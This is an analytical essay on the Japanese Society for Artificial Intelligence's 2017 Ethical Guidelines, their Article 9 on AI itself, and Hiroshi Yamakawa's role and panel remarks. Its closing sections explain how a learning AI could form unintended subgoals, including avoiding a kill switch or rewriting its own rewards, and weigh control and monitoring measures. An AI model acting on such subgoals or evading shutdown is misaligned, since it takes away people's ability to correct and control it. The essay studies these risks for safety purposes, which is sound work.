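# Hiroshi Yamakawa and the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence

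## The ethics committee and the record of Yamakawa's place in it

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), Japan's learned society for AI researchers, set up an Ethics Committee in 2014 to discuss the effects of AI on society. Under its first chair, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, the committee published a draft code of ethics for AI researchers in June 2016. It then revised the draft, and the JSAI's board approved the result as the nine-article Ethical Guidelines in February 2017.

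Hiroshi Yamakawa is a Japanese researcher who works towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) modelled on the brain. In May 2017 he sat on the panel when the committee discussed the new guidelines in public, and he was editor-in-chief of the society's journal that same spring. The surviving documents do not support the conclusion, easily drawn from these two roles, that he helped write the guidelines, but they do not quite rule it out.

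### Yamakawa's posts

Yamakawa described his career in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published as *Full Transcript* (2017). He studied physics, turned to neural networks during his doctorate in 1989, and wrote his thesis on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. He joined Fujitsu Laboratories in 1992. In December 2013 he, Matsuo and Yuuji Ichisugi, of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, began a series of open seminars on what they called the whole brain architecture. The chairman of Dwango, an internet company best known for a video-sharing site, attended one in 2014. The chairman had been staging matches between professional shogi players and computers, had seen the professionals begin to lose, and wanted an AI laboratory. Yamakawa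 received an offer and was the director of the Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory when it opened in October 2014.

The laboratory studied AGI, meaning AI that can acquire many different abilities through experience, whereas ordinary AI serves one task. Yamakawa's test for AGI is whether a system can solve problems that its designers did not have in mind when they built it. He proposes building such a system by copying the brain's overall plan. Engineers would take separate machine-learning programs, each doing roughly the work of one brain region, and connect them as those regions are connected. The brain is only a coarse reference, so nobody has to understand or reproduce it in detail. Yamakawa expected that a machine built on this plan would more easily share human values, and that a common plan would let many developers contribute parts, so that no one company would own the finished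 system.

The second benefit is the concern of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a Japanese non-profit that promotes open development of AGI modelled on the architecture of the brain. In 2017 Yamakawa chaired it, and Matsuo, the head of the JSAI's Ethics Committee, was a vice-chair. They worked together there for at least the last months of the committee's revision of its text, and perhaps throughout it. They had also run seminars together since before the committee existed, so they had ample opportunity to talk about AI ethics. Neither man left a statement on whether anything Yamakawa said in such talks reached the guidelines.

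Yamakawa co-founded a special interest group on AGI within the JSAI and became editor-in-chief of the society's journal. The Future of Life Institute's introduction to the interview gives him that title, and he referred to his "current role as the editorial chairman". The undated biography *Dr. Hiroshi Yamakawa* describes him as the society's former chief editor at a time when he still directed the Dwango laboratory and chaired the WBAI. Information and Media Technologies' *The Editorial Board* lists him and Ryutaro Ichise as the society's representatives on the board of a journal that several Japanese computing societies ran jointly. That list is also undated and concerns a different publication, so it doesn't help date his term at the JSAI's own journal.

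### Why the society formed an ethics committee

There are two accounts of the committee's origin. According to *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023), a study of Japanese policy that draws on official documents and three interviews, the committee resulted directly from a sexism scandal. The editorial board of the JSAI's journal had held a competition among members for a new front cover. The winning picture showed a humanoid maid in the form of a young woman, holding a broom and a book. Critics on social media called it sexist and took the choice as evidence that a society run overwhelmingly by men had given no thought to how the picture would look to anyone else. Arisa Ema, a JSAI member who studies the relationship between science and society, then successfully lobbied for an ethics committee.

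Matsuo described the committee's purpose without mentioning the cover. In JSAI's *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is the JSAI Ethics Committee?"), the slides for its public session in June 2016, he said its mission was to clarify the concepts involved in AI's effects on society, good and bad, share them with the public and debate them. In the statement that accompanied the finished guidelines, Matsuo (2017) similarly wrote of a duty to lead the discussion in Japan with the expertise of the society's members.

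These accounts are compatible, since one concerns what prompted the committee and the other what it decided to do. There is good evidence that the cover was the trigger. The 2023 study's account of Ema's lobbying cites a 2015 article by Matsuo and others and a later piece by Ema, so some of the evidence comes from committee members themselves. Hiromitsu Hattori, another early member, traced his own interest in AI and society to the public reaction to what he called the cover problem. He wrote this in his biographical note to Matsuo, Takeda, Nishida and colleagues' *人工知能と倫理* (2016) ("Artificial intelligence and ethics"), an article the committee wrote for the society's journal. The same notes record that Matsuo was the journal's editor-in-chief for 2012–13, immediately before he became the ethics chair. Yet the 2023 study notes that the final guidelines don't mention sexism or gender discrimination,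 the subject that started the affair, and concludes that the JSAI had come to treat a fault in its own outlook as a failure of public relations.

By 2016 Matsuo had a different worry. AI was booming, he observed on the slides, but nobody agreed on how to define it or how fast it would advance, so someone outside the field might at any moment issue a poorly considered set of "three laws of AI", modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He did not want the subject to become a tool of politics or marketing. To prevent that, he thought, researchers needed a voice the public would listen to, and a code of ethics for researchers was one concrete thing they could put forward for criticism.

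This can partly be read as a profession guarding its territory, but the committee's article shows that Matsuo and his colleagues had tried to find three simple laws of their own. They gave up because the questions were too many and too varied, such as who owns a model trained on other people's data, and whether people have a right to have their petty offences go unnoticed once street cameras can detect every one. The committee also described a problem in privacy law. Japanese law protects information that can identify a person, but whether a piece of data does so depends on how good the identifying program is, and these programs keep improving. The committee thought all of this led to the question of what kind of society people want, and it called on scholars in the humanities and social sciences to join in.

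### Whether Yamakawa belonged to the committee

Matsuo's slides of June 2016 list all nine members of the committee: Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University, Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo, Hideaki Takeda of the National Institute of Informatics, the science-fiction writer Satoshi Hase, the consultant Makoto Shiono, Hattori of Ritsumeikan University, Matsuo, Ema, and the science writer Katsue Nagakura. Hori and Nishida were both former presidents of the society. The committee's journal article, accepted on 22 August 2016, carries the same nine names. Yamakawa appears in neither list, so he was not a member when the committee wrote the Draft Code, and there is no sign that he had joined by late August.

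Yamakawa's name first appears alongside those of the 2016 committee members in the reports of the open discussion on 24 May 2017, the committee's public session at that year's conference. JSAI's English summary lists ten panelists and two moderators. All nine of the 2016 members took part, seven as panelists and two, Ema and Nagakura, as moderators. The other three panelists were Yamakawa, Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications, and Danit Gal, from an ethics initiative of the engineers' association IEEE.

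The organisers called Gal a guest. The introduction in the longer Japanese report, JSAI's *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会* (2017), also welcomes Gal as the guest but doesn't use that label for Yamakawa or Kurihara. This is the best argument for Yamakawa's membership of the committee, because if Gal was the only outsider, the other two newcomers may well have been new members. But they may equally have been JSAI members whom the organisers asked to take part for the evening, since nobody would call an officer of the society a guest at its own conference.

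A place on a panel is not reliable evidence of committee membership, as an earlier panel shows. Shun Tutiya, a professor, was a panelist at the open discussion of June 2016. Matsuo later quoted with approval Tutiya's remark that the public needed to know that AI researchers "are not mad scientists". Matsuo called Tutiya a panelist, and the slides from that session do not list Tutiya among the committee's nine members. The 2023 study nonetheless attributes the remark to another member of the committee. It also appears to misname the committee's science-fiction writer as Taiyo Fujii, when the slides, the journal article and the 2017 panel all have Hase. Just as the study treated Tutiya as a member, anyone working from the 2017 report alone could infer Yamakawa's membership from his place on the panel.

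Yamakawa's own statements do not settle whether he was a member, though they are slight evidence that he was not. When the Future of Life Institute asked what researchers ought to be doing about the effects of AGI, he replied that "we" had established the ethics body and then the guidelines. In context, "we" seems to mean the Japanese AI community. He named Matsuo as the body's head and did not claim a seat on it for himself. He also dated its foundation to May 2015, but the log of meetings in JSAI's *倫理委員会の開催* (2016) lists the first on 15 December 2014. A founding member would be unlikely to make that mistake. He may well have been thinking of the committee's first public session, on 1 June 2015, when most of the society would have become aware of it.

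The introduction to that interview lists eight posts, including visiting and honorary positions at universities and research institutes, and the undated biography adds a ninth. Neither includes the Ethics Committee. People often leave committee work out of such lists, so the omission is weak evidence by itself, but it is somewhat more notable because these lists are long and the interview was about AI safety.

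Answering this question requires the committee's roster as it stood in the winter of 2016–17, or minutes that name those present. The committee's website, which opened on 6 June 2016, has a roster page, listed in the menu above JSAI's *お知らせ* ("Notices"). A later page of *お知らせ* records that the society updated the roster on 6 August 2018, when it also posted a greeting from a new chair. That version would show who sat on the committee after Matsuo's time as chair, more than a year too late for this question.

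No document found so far shows when Yamakawa joined the committee, or that he joined at all. If he joined before the panel, he did so between late August 2016 and May 2017. The committee held three ordinary meetings in that period, on 26 September, 19 December and 22 February. It finished revising the Draft Code in December, and the text had been approved by the spring, so he could have worked on the final version only if he joined before the revision ended.

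### The editorial committee's comments on the draft

Yamakawa might also have affected the guidelines through the editorial committee of the JSAI. According to Matsuo's statement of February 2017, the Ethics Committee revised the Draft Code in response to criticism from the audience at the open discussion, members of the public who wrote in online, specialists in ethics, and the editorial committee. If Yamakawa headed the editorial committee at the time, he was well placed to comment.

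Yamakawa was probably already editor of the journal when the comments came in, between the committee's publication of the draft in June 2016 and its completion of the revision that December. The direct evidence is from a few months later. In an interview published in October 2017, he called the editorship his current role. He must have given the interview in the spring or early summer, because he mentioned a government forum held in the middle of March "this year" and a series of articles on the technological singularity that he was planning for the journal from its July issue. The only evidence for the previous autumn is the pattern of the society's appointments. Matsuo edited the journal for 2012–13, and Hori and Nishida were presidents for 2008–09 and 2010–11. If editors kept serving two-year terms from each even-numbered year, without a resignation or extension, the term that covered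 the spring of 2017 began in 2016, in time for the draft.

The journal's editors would have known the committee's work well. The journal printed an article on the committee's activities in 2015 and a report of its first public session later that year. It published the long article on AI and ethics in September 2016, while the draft was open for comment.

None of this is enough to attribute any part of the guidelines to Yamakawa. Matsuo credited the comments to the editorial committee as a whole. He did not describe the comments or say which articles changed because of them, and the only commentator he named in the statement was Tutiya. An editor-in-chief may write such comments himself or forward those of his colleagues, and Matsuo's one sentence on the subject is consistent with either.

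## The 2017 Ethical Guidelines and the article addressed to AI itself

The text the editors commented on changed considerably in the eight months between its first publication and its approval. According to Matsuo, the committee could not agree on what the ethics of AI might be, so it decided to settle the ethics of researchers first and build on that. The Draft Code of June 2016 had ten articles about the conduct of people who research and develop AI. Article 9 of the finished guidelines, which applies the guidelines to AI itself, was added during the revision.

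### From the Draft Code to the approved text

The draft is dated 6 June 2016, and JSAI's notices list its publication the next day. In an opening note, the committee warned that the draft was for discussion at that month's conference and was not the society's official view. On 30 June the committee published a report of the open discussion, with answers to the audience's comments. It then took comments online and had a revised version in December. On 28 February 2017 the society announced that its board had approved the guidelines.

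Matsuo gave two accounts of the order of events around December. In his written statement, the comments from ethicists and the editorial committee came before the December revision. At the society's open discussion in May 2017, reported in *【開催報告（詳細版）】2017年度人工知能学会全国大会「公開討論」* (2017), he said that the committee wrote the revised version in December, received comments from the editorial committee and the board, and then revised it again. The second account fits better with other remarks made that evening. Takeda said that the draft's "should" was changed to "strive to" in discussions at the board, so that the guidelines would not impose obligations. Matsuo, closing the session, recalled that people had complained about the wording and that the board had once rejected the text. Neither man said when or why the board rejected it, but the softer wording appears to have been a condition of the board's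 approval.

If the editors commented after the December revision, they did so only a few months before the spring of 2017, when Yamakawa was certainly editor-in-chief. The text was also still open to change in the new year. Both points make it slightly more likely that he saw the text before its approval, but they are not evidence of what he thought of it.

A comparison of JSAI's draft with the final Japanese text supports Takeda's account. The draft's first article required researchers to eliminate threats to human safety when they designed, developed or operated AI, but in the final version members "strive to" eliminate them. The final text still requires members to warn society of potential dangers and forbids them to harm others by violating their information or property.

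The committee changed the draft's content as well as its verb endings. The draft had an article on the "enlightenment of society", under which researchers would teach the public what AI could and could not do, and argue for what they believed to be right when the public was mistaken. The committee replaced this with an article on dialogue, in which members learn from society. It also dropped researchers' duty to repair harm they had caused unintentionally, and a rule against using personal data for a new purpose without consent.

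In June 2016 the committee's article on fairness ruled out discrimination by race, nationality, religion, sex, occupation or disability. In the final text, the committee removed this list and only asked members to take care not to discriminate when they develop AI. The omission of gender that the 2023 study of Japanese policy criticised therefore resulted from the revision. The cut was strange, considering how the committee came into being, and nobody on the panel explained it.

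In the draft's preamble, the committee observed that AI, because of its generality and latent autonomy, might affect humanity in areas its developers had not foreseen. Yamakawa spoke about the same two properties in May 2017, but he was not a member of the committee when it wrote about them.

The English version of the guidelines is stricter than the Japanese. In JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines*, members "need to eliminate" the threat to safety and "shall undertake and comply with these guidelines", while in the Japanese they try to keep the guidelines in mind as they act. The English also keeps the draft's description of AI as a "resource" and lacks the word "dignity", which appears beside human rights in the final Japanese. The translator probably worked from an intermediate version, perhaps the December one. If so, that version already contained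 Article 9, since the English includes it. The Japanese is the better guide to what the board approved.

### The nine articles

In outline, JSAI's final Japanese text runs as follows:

1. Members contribute to the peace, safety and welfare of humanity, protect human rights and dignity, and strive to remove threats to human safety.
2. They respect laws, intellectual property and agreements, and do not use AI with the intention of harming others.
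3. They respect privacy and handle personal information lawfully.
4. They are fair, recognise that AI may bring about inequality, and strive to let humanity use AI fairly and equally.
5. They attend to the safety and controllability of AI and try to inform and caution its users.
6. They make no false or unclear claims and explain the limits of the AI they have developed.
7. They check the results of their work, warn society of dangers, and try to prevent misuse and to protect those who report it.
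8. They learn from society through dialogue and work unceasingly to improve their own abilities.
9. AI must be able to observe the guidelines as members do, if it is to become a member of society or something equivalent.

The first eight articles address the society's members, and the society did not plan to enforce them. In his statement, Matsuo ruled out, for the time being, any system for checking whether submitted papers or research projects conformed to them. The committee would revise the guidelines if most members and most of the public wanted a practical procedure. When an audience member asked in May 2017 whether the guidelines restricted research, Matsuo replied that they did not and that the society was a free place.

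His colleagues were not entirely satisfied with this position. Nishida distinguished constraints that institutions impose from those that researchers hold in their own minds. He did not expect the guidelines to lead directly to regulation, but he thought that having no constraint at all would not be quite right, because researchers should not think only of papers and business. Takeda suggested that the next generation of AI research might need a real requirement that researchers identify and assess the social effects of a new technology, including the bad ones.

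Ema opened the same session by distinguishing research ethics, AI ethics and ethical AI. Research ethics concerns the responsibility and misconduct of researchers in any field. AI ethics covers the principles by which people should develop and govern AI, and its effects on law, the economy and society. Ethical AI means AI that itself behaves morally. She took the idea from neuroethics, which includes both the ethics of neuroscience and the neuroscience of ethics. According to JSAI's English report of her talk, she placed the guidelines mostly under research ethics, whereas the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute had dealt broadly with AI ethics and had also touched on ethical AI. Article 9 belongs under ethical AI. The JSAI's text thus covers the ethics of researchers and of AI itself, with rather little on who should govern AI.

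### What Article 9 would demand of a machine

The English version of Article 9 has "must abide by", where the Japanese has "must be able to observe", which is a test of capacity. In both languages the article sets a condition for an AI to become a member of society, so it does not bind machines that are merely in use. Matsuo said that the committee did not have present technology in mind. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the guidelines do not specify who would decide on membership. Matsuo added that if an AI that met the condition built another AI, the new one would have to comply as well. He called this property recursive and, in his written statement, compared it with Asimov's laws.

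Some of the duties in Articles 1 to 8 suit a machine much better than others. Privacy and security are the easiest to apply. Engineers can limit which personal data a program may read, record what it does with them, and test whether it reveals any. They can also test whether a system stops when its operator tells it to. A program can follow licences and access rules, as Article 2 would require, but the ban on using AI with harmful intent assumes an agent with intentions.

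Fairness and honesty are harder. One can measure whether a program rejects women more often than equally qualified men, but people have to choose the measure first, and they disagree about which one is fair. One can count a program's false statements, but in a person, integrity also means not asserting what one believes to be false, and people dispute whether a machine has beliefs.

Conscience and self-development most clearly presuppose a person. The preamble says researchers act "in accordance with their own conscience and acumen", and Article 9 presumably covers this, since it refers to the guidelines as a whole. A program that behaves well only because its designers made it do so has no conscience in the ordinary sense. A learning program improves with practice, but the self-development in Article 8 is that of professionals who work to improve themselves because they think they ought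 to.

Some duties also change their meaning when applied to AI, because the committee wrote them for the people who make it and Article 9 transfers them unaltered. Under Article 4, members strive to let humanity use AI fairly and equally, so an AI that complied would have to strive to make itself available to everyone. Under Article 5, it would have to help keep itself controllable. Unceasing self-improvement, a virtue in a researcher, could well undermine that control in an AI.

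### Gal's objections and the committee's replies

Danit Gal, the panel's guest from the IEEE, called it revolutionary to hold researchers and their technology to the same high standard, and thought that AI developers elsewhere lacked the humility of a society that wanted to learn from the public. Then she questioned Article 9. She asked how people could build a machine in the image of human intelligence, which they do not understand, and how they could hold an AI responsible for its decisions when people had made its data, its algorithms and the system itself. She also asked whether the Japanese meant to treat AI as an equal, a servant, or a superior whose decisions surpassed human ones.

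She warned of a double standard. When Hori asked what she meant, she answered that people expect a machine to be as rational, moral and accountable as a person, but nobody has yet made a machine that can bear responsibility. If the guidelines counted AI as a member of society, she said, they would have to give it duties and responsibilities, and she thought the committee had not considered this. Later in the evening she asked whether people would grant an AI partner rights such as freedom of expression and the freedom to make its own decisions.

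Her complaint about duties is only partly fair, since Article 9 applies eight articles of duties to AI. The guidelines don't specify who is liable for a breach, and they don't mention rights for AI. They also contain a double standard that Gal did not point out. The board had softened many of the members' duties so that members need only strive to fulfill them. Members who fail remain members, while an AI has to show that it can comply before it is admitted.

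Matsuo defended the article as a provocation. He said Japan had long imagined people living alongside robots, citing the cartoon robot Astro Boy and the myriad gods of Japanese tradition. He added that Japan had more industrial robots per head than any other country and that its public had little resistance to them. The article's message to this public was that if they came to regard an AI as they regard a human being, it should follow the guidelines too. He expected many readers to ask whether this was possible, and he wanted them to, because the question would interest them in the technology and in what ethics is. One online comment had accused the committee of confusing present AI with future AI, and Matsuo conceded that the text mixed the two.

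The article worked as a provocation, at least on this panel, which spent much of its time discussing it. But this defence doesn't answer Gal's objection, because the questions a rule raises still need answers, even if the rule exists to raise them.

Nishida came closer to giving one. He said that he had pushed for Article 9, and he is the only person known to have done so. He reasoned that AI would make decisions by itself that affected people's lives, as in self-driving cars, or their property, as in financial trading. Society wants to prevent harm from such systems, but its laws and customs developed to govern dealings between people. He therefore saw some sense in giving AI social status, or legal status like a corporation's. On this view AI doesn't need a conscience, since a company can be sued without having one. But a company has assets to pay damages and directors who can be held to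 account, and Nishida did not say what an AI would have instead.

Hase, the novelist, gave a simpler reason, saying that the committee used the human ethical standard to draw a line between AI and people because nobody can at present specify a more ethical one. He could imagine rewriting Article 9 if AI became more ethical than people, or if research exposed a decisive flaw in human thinking that AI could avoid. Hori declined to say whether AI should be an equal, a servant or a superior, because he thought society as a whole should decide. He read the article as a question about what people should consider if somebody builds an AI that could become a member of society.

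Four members of the committee explained the article, and they did not entirely agree. Hori and Matsuo saw it as a way to open a discussion, whereas Nishida wanted it to help with machines that were already on their way. On rights, Nishida thought an AI partner should have freedom of expression because it might have better things to say than people do. That argument relies on the benefit to listeners, so it would not protect an AI with nothing useful to say. Hase replied that an AI could not have rights equal to a person's unless it could first communicate and account for itself. These were opinions given that night, and none of them is in the guidelines.

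### The charge of ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means adopting ethical principles to look responsible and put off regulation. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* examines the Japanese government's AI principles of 2014 to 2023 in this light. Officials and their advisers mostly relied on studying ethical, legal and social issues (ELSI). According to the paper, this method suited the government's utopian picture of technology and concealed a deeply conservative approach that reproduced inequality and discrimination behind progressive language. The paper also quotes Munn, a critic who considers AI principles in general meaningless, isolated and "toothless".

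The study mainly criticizes the government, but its criticism of the method also applies to the JSAI, because the Ethics Committee awards its own AI ELSI prize. "Toothless" is also a fair description of the guidelines. Matsuo probably would not have disputed it, since he described their content as obvious. He hoped that stating it would earn the society enough public recognition to start a dialogue.

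Ethics washing requires more than a lack of sanctions. It must also create a false impression or delay regulation. The committee said openly that it had no plan to enforce the guidelines, and there is no evidence that any regulator held back because of them. Matsuo did care about researchers' reputation and had wanted them to speak before outsiders did, which is closer to ethics washing. The revision is a better reason for criticism than the lack of sanctions, because it weakened the text before approval and removed the explicit ban on sex discrimination.

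### The committee's statements after 2017

The committee returned to discrimination against women in its next major statement. On 10 December 2019, under a later chair, it issued JSAI's *Statement on Machine Learning and Fairness* (2019) jointly with machine-learning groups from two other Japanese societies. The statement cites Amazon's recruitment system, which the company stopped using after finding that it disadvantaged women. At a symposium the following month, the organisers said a more immediate cause was an incident in November 2019, when a self-described AI researcher blamed machine learning for his own discriminatory remarks.

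The three groups answered that machine learning is only a tool to assist human decisions, and that people decide how to use it. JSAI explained in its Japanese text that a program that predicts the future from a biased past can reproduce the bias. The groups also promised to research machine learning that contributes to fairness.

This differs greatly from the idea of a machine as a member of society. In their symposium slides, which JSAI published, the organisers explained that the statement concerns "machine learning" rather than "AI" because the word AI has too many meanings. One meaning they listed was an imaginary machine in human form, with AGI as the example. AGI was Yamakawa's field, and it is the kind of AI to which Article 9 is most likely ever to apply. The two texts do not contradict each other, since the statement is about present tools and Article 9 is about a possible future,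 but by 2020 the committee evidently found it more useful to discuss the tools.

The committee's news list on JSAI's website includes a message on large generative models, dated 25 April 2023, and a proposal for the society's fortieth anniversary, dated 13 June 2026. The proposal's title does not mention the guidelines, and no other item since August 2021 announces a revision of them. It is not established whether the proposal changes Article 9. The guidelines' closing rule requires the board to approve any revision.

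## Yamakawa's argument at the open discussion of May 2017

The open discussion lasted a hundred minutes, and according to JSAI, about half of the audience came from outside the society. After talks by Ema and Matsuo, the audience watched two video messages, in which John Havens introduced the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and Richard Mallah introduced the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles. The panel then argued about Article 9. Yamakawa spoke only once, in the second half, after the conversation turned to weapons.

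Shiono, the consultant, said there was almost no debate in Japan about autonomous weapons and asked Gal how things stood abroad. She answered that armies already used such weapons and that she had helped develop them during her military service in Israel. She said it was easy to call for a ban, but some countries would carry on regardless. Shiono asked whether researchers should have to think about such things at all. Gal said it was a heavy burden for engineers and part of her wanted to spare them, but she thought they had to be involved because the same system can kill or defend. She then asked the engineers on the panel whether they should build such a technology just because they could.

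Yamakawa answered first and at the greatest length. The panel transcript, which JSAI published only in Japanese, shows that he took the question to be about advanced AI in general and asked which of its properties makes it dangerous, without discussing weapons.

### Generality and autonomy

He began with generality, the property that sets AGI apart from ordinary AI. He said AI engineers had concentrated on it because it is a practical measure for ranking systems. AI becomes more general by degrees, and he thought the effects, good and bad, were mostly gradual increases in those that specialised AI already has. He therefore saw little need to stress harms that come from generality alone.

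Yamakawa used the word "autonomy" in a practical sense, to describe a subordinate who decides for himself how to carry out his boss's instructions. Such a subordinate is more capable than one who needs every step spelled out, but also riskier, because he does things the boss never mentioned. Philosophers often use the word for something more demanding, such as living by principles one has accepted as one's own. A system could be autonomous in Yamakawa's sense while pursuing a goal it never evaluates.

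He added that autonomy is of little use by itself. A baby moves its arms and legs on its own initiative but achieves almost nothing. A system must become fairly general before it can explore the world safely and usefully. He therefore saw generality as a precondition for useful autonomy, but distinguished between the two.

JSAI's summaries of the session equate generality with autonomy. According to the English summary, the panelists commented, in answer to Gal, "that having generality means having autonomy". It does not name a speaker. The Japanese summary contains the same statement, so the error did not come from the translation. The statement is probably a shortened version of Yamakawa's remark about the precondition, since he was the only panelist to discuss generality in answer to Gal.

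Yamakawa's argument relies on generality being separate from autonomy. If it is, engineers could in principle build a more general and very capable system that acts only when somebody asks it to and only as far as they ask. Otherwise, every step towards AGI would bring the danger of autonomy with it, and it would make no sense to play down the harms of generality alone.

The transcript is better evidence of Yamakawa's view than the summary, though perhaps not of his exact words. His answer is much more polished than the others, so he or an editor may have tidied it before JSAI posted it on 15 June. The summary, posted two minutes later, could then preserve a looser remark he made at the discussion. The English version of the detailed report omits the panel, so readers who don't know Japanese can't check.

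### How means become ends

Yamakawa next explained where an autonomous system's goals come from. He said that the system's own values drive its autonomy, and that in many higher animals those values come, roughly speaking, from reinforcement learning. This kind of learning can turn a means into an end, as when a child comes to understand the value of money. In his terms, the system derives subgoals from the main goal it was given, adopting each one because reaching it helps with another goal.

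An invented example, not Yamakawa's, shows the mechanism. Suppose a sweet is worth 10 to a learning program, and a coin buys one sweet, one step later. The program discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a sweet one step away is worth nine-tenths as much as a sweet now. The coin is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, although nobody gave the program any reward for coins.

The program does not need to be told this figure, because it can learn it from experience. Let the coin's value start at 0, and let the program correct half of its error after each purchase:

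new value = old value + 0.5 × (0.9 × 10 − old value)

The coin is worth 4.5 after one purchase, 6.75 after two and about 7.9 after three, and its value keeps rising towards 9. By the same rule, an errand that earns a coin one step earlier comes to be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so value spreads backwards from the sweet to whatever leads to it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who analysed methods of this kind, wrote that their earliest well-known use was in Samuel's checkers program (Sutton, 1988). The program compared its evaluations of two successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier evaluation.

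So far this supports Yamakawa, because the designers specified only the sweet and the program now works to get coins. But the coin's value is derived from the sweet's, so the coin is not yet a final goal. If the shop stops selling sweets, the same rule lowers the coin's value from 9 to 4.5, then to 2.25, and soon to almost nothing. The program keeps collecting coins for a while, from something like habit, and then stops. In this it differs from a miser, who wants money even when there is nothing left to buy.

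Yamakawa went further than the example, saying that a highly autonomous AI that changes its value system will create new goals and intentions as it interacts with its environment, even if people designed its original main goal. "Value system" could mean the program's estimates of what is useful, which change in any reinforcement learner, or the standard by which it judges usefulness, which stays fixed in the ordinary textbook design. His example of the child and the money fits either reading, and he did not say which he meant.

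Herd, Read and colleagues defend the stronger reading in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*. They also use money as an example and argue that in people, whatever predicts a reward becomes rewarding in itself. They call the resulting change of goals motivation drift. Their most telling example is a Christian who helps the poor in obedience to God, loses the faith, and still believes that the poor deserve help. His subgoal has outlasted the goal that produced it, which the coin could not do for long. Whether an artificial system would behave like the coin collector or the former Christian depends on how engineers build it. Yamakawa's point is therefore stronger for AI modelled on the brain, the kind he hoped to build, than for AI in general.

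But his warning does not depend on the stronger reading, because a subgoal can do harm while still serving the goal it came from. Kurihara, who spoke next, imagined an AI told to make its master comfortable. It might well decide to keep visitors out, even though nobody had asked for that and its final goal had not changed.

### Switches, detection and prevention

Yamakawa proposed three defences. Developers should install something like kill switches at various levels, which would detect when a system deviates and react. They should also learn to detect dangerous subgoals and intentions that the system has produced. Finally, they should develop techniques to prevent such subgoals from forming.

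Yamakawa did not explain what the levels would be or what would count as a deviation, and by his own account a deviation is hard to define. A good subordinate is valuable because he does things his boss did not mention. A switch that fired at every unrequested action would remove this usefulness along with the risk, so its designers would have to know in advance which unrequested actions are bad.

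A kill switch also has a weakness that follows from Yamakawa's own account of subgoals. A program that is switched off gets no more sweets. If it can foresee this, avoiding the switch acquires value in the same way the coin did, without any designer intending it. Herd and colleagues likewise think it uncertain whether something much cleverer than people can be contained indefinitely. This doesn't make switches useless for weaker systems, which included every system in 2017. Yamakawa later became more doubtful about control. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity", 2024), he saw limits in any approach that treats a superintelligence as a mere tool.

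Detecting subgoals would help because it could give a warning before the system acts. In the coin example this is easy, since an engineer can read off the number 9. In a large neural network, the equivalent of that number may be spread over very many numbers, with nothing to mark it as a goal. Kurihara later addressed the general problem of oversight in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* ("The truth about AI threat theories and the coexistence of people and AI"). He observed that no engineer now understands all the code of an ordinary operating system, and concluded that the realistic method was for AI to monitor AI, which leaves people less and less room to intervene. Somebody must then check the monitor's own subgoals.

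Herd and colleagues find that one way of preventing bad subgoals makes other problems worse. It fixes the system's goals permanently and makes the system work out from them, every time, what each action would lead to, so the coin would never have a stored value of its own. But the designers have to define the goal exactly, and the system may come to understand the definition differently as it learns more about the world. A system that starts out making people happy in ordinary ways might conclude that forcing heroin on them would make them happier. Working everything out afresh is also extremely slow, which is why people are thought to do it for only some of their decisions. A design closer to human motivation avoids some of these problems but brings back the drift. The chapter adds that a system able to edit itself could rewrite its motivation to make its rewards easier to get.

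Yamakawa reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He said that if engineers want to stop dangerous subgoals from forming, they come back to the problem in Article 9 of how to give AI an ethical sense like that of people. For Yamakawa this ethical sense is a safety device, which is a different use of the article from those its drafters gave that evening. A system that can invent its own subgoals needs an ethical sense as soon as it can do harm, whether or not anybody regards it as a member of society.

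### Whether engineers should build what they can

Yamakawa addressed Gal's question only at the end. He said that AI was producing large profits, which companies reinvested in more AI, and that effective regulation seemed difficult. To an AI expert, stopping development itself therefore looked nearly impossible. He concluded that experts should accept that it would continue and should supply technology that benefits humanity and reduces the risks.

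This doesn't quite answer Gal, who asked what engineers should do, not what the field as a whole would do. Any engineer can refuse to take part, even if nobody can stop the field. The usual reply is that refusal changes nothing, because somebody less careful will do the work instead. That may be true, but then the careful engineer has to show that taking part does more to reduce the danger than to hasten it. This is easy to show for a better kill switch but harder for AGI itself, which Yamakawa's organisation was set up to promote. He did not try to make the case for AGI at the panel. He may have thought it was enough to aim, as he had said at the outset, to bring the earliest AGI into harmony with humanity.

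The other engineers were blunter. Kurihara said that engineers could not refuse to make a technology they were able to make, but that they had to do it properly. Hattori said he had to answer that he would build whatever was technically possible. He thought most engineers sincerely believe that their work improves society, and he wanted to look for better ways of using the results. Takeda would build it too, but he called Kurihara's view "probably an excuse", since nobody knows whether what they have made will actually improve anything. The criticism fits Hattori better, because he had just appealed to engineers' good intentions. The Japanese summary reports this willingness to build but the English one leaves it out, so the panel appears more cautious in English than it was.

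Hori was the only one to say that he himself would never do research connected with the military. He complained that Shiono's question about military work was too crude, because the answer could differ for an individual, a community, a learned society and a country. He also conceded that any technology might have military uses, and that even a shogi program could help plan a campaign. He thought the society could ask its members to give the public accurate information, imagine possible misuse as far as they were able, and try to prevent it. Hori refused military research without expecting his refusal to stop it, and Yamakawa's position lacks this kind of refusal.

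On autonomy, Kurihara was Yamakawa's closest ally. He wanted to replace the contrast between "strong" and "weak" AI with the question of whether an AI is a tool or autonomous. He said that present AI was a tool and that people still designed what judgements it could make. Once an AI began to find its own purposes, people would be tested by a kind of machine they had never dealt with. But he stressed the danger that bad people could do more damage with an autonomous AI than with a tool, whereas in Yamakawa's account trouble can start without bad intent, when a well-meaning boss gives a harmless instruction and the problem lies in how the subordinate carries it out.

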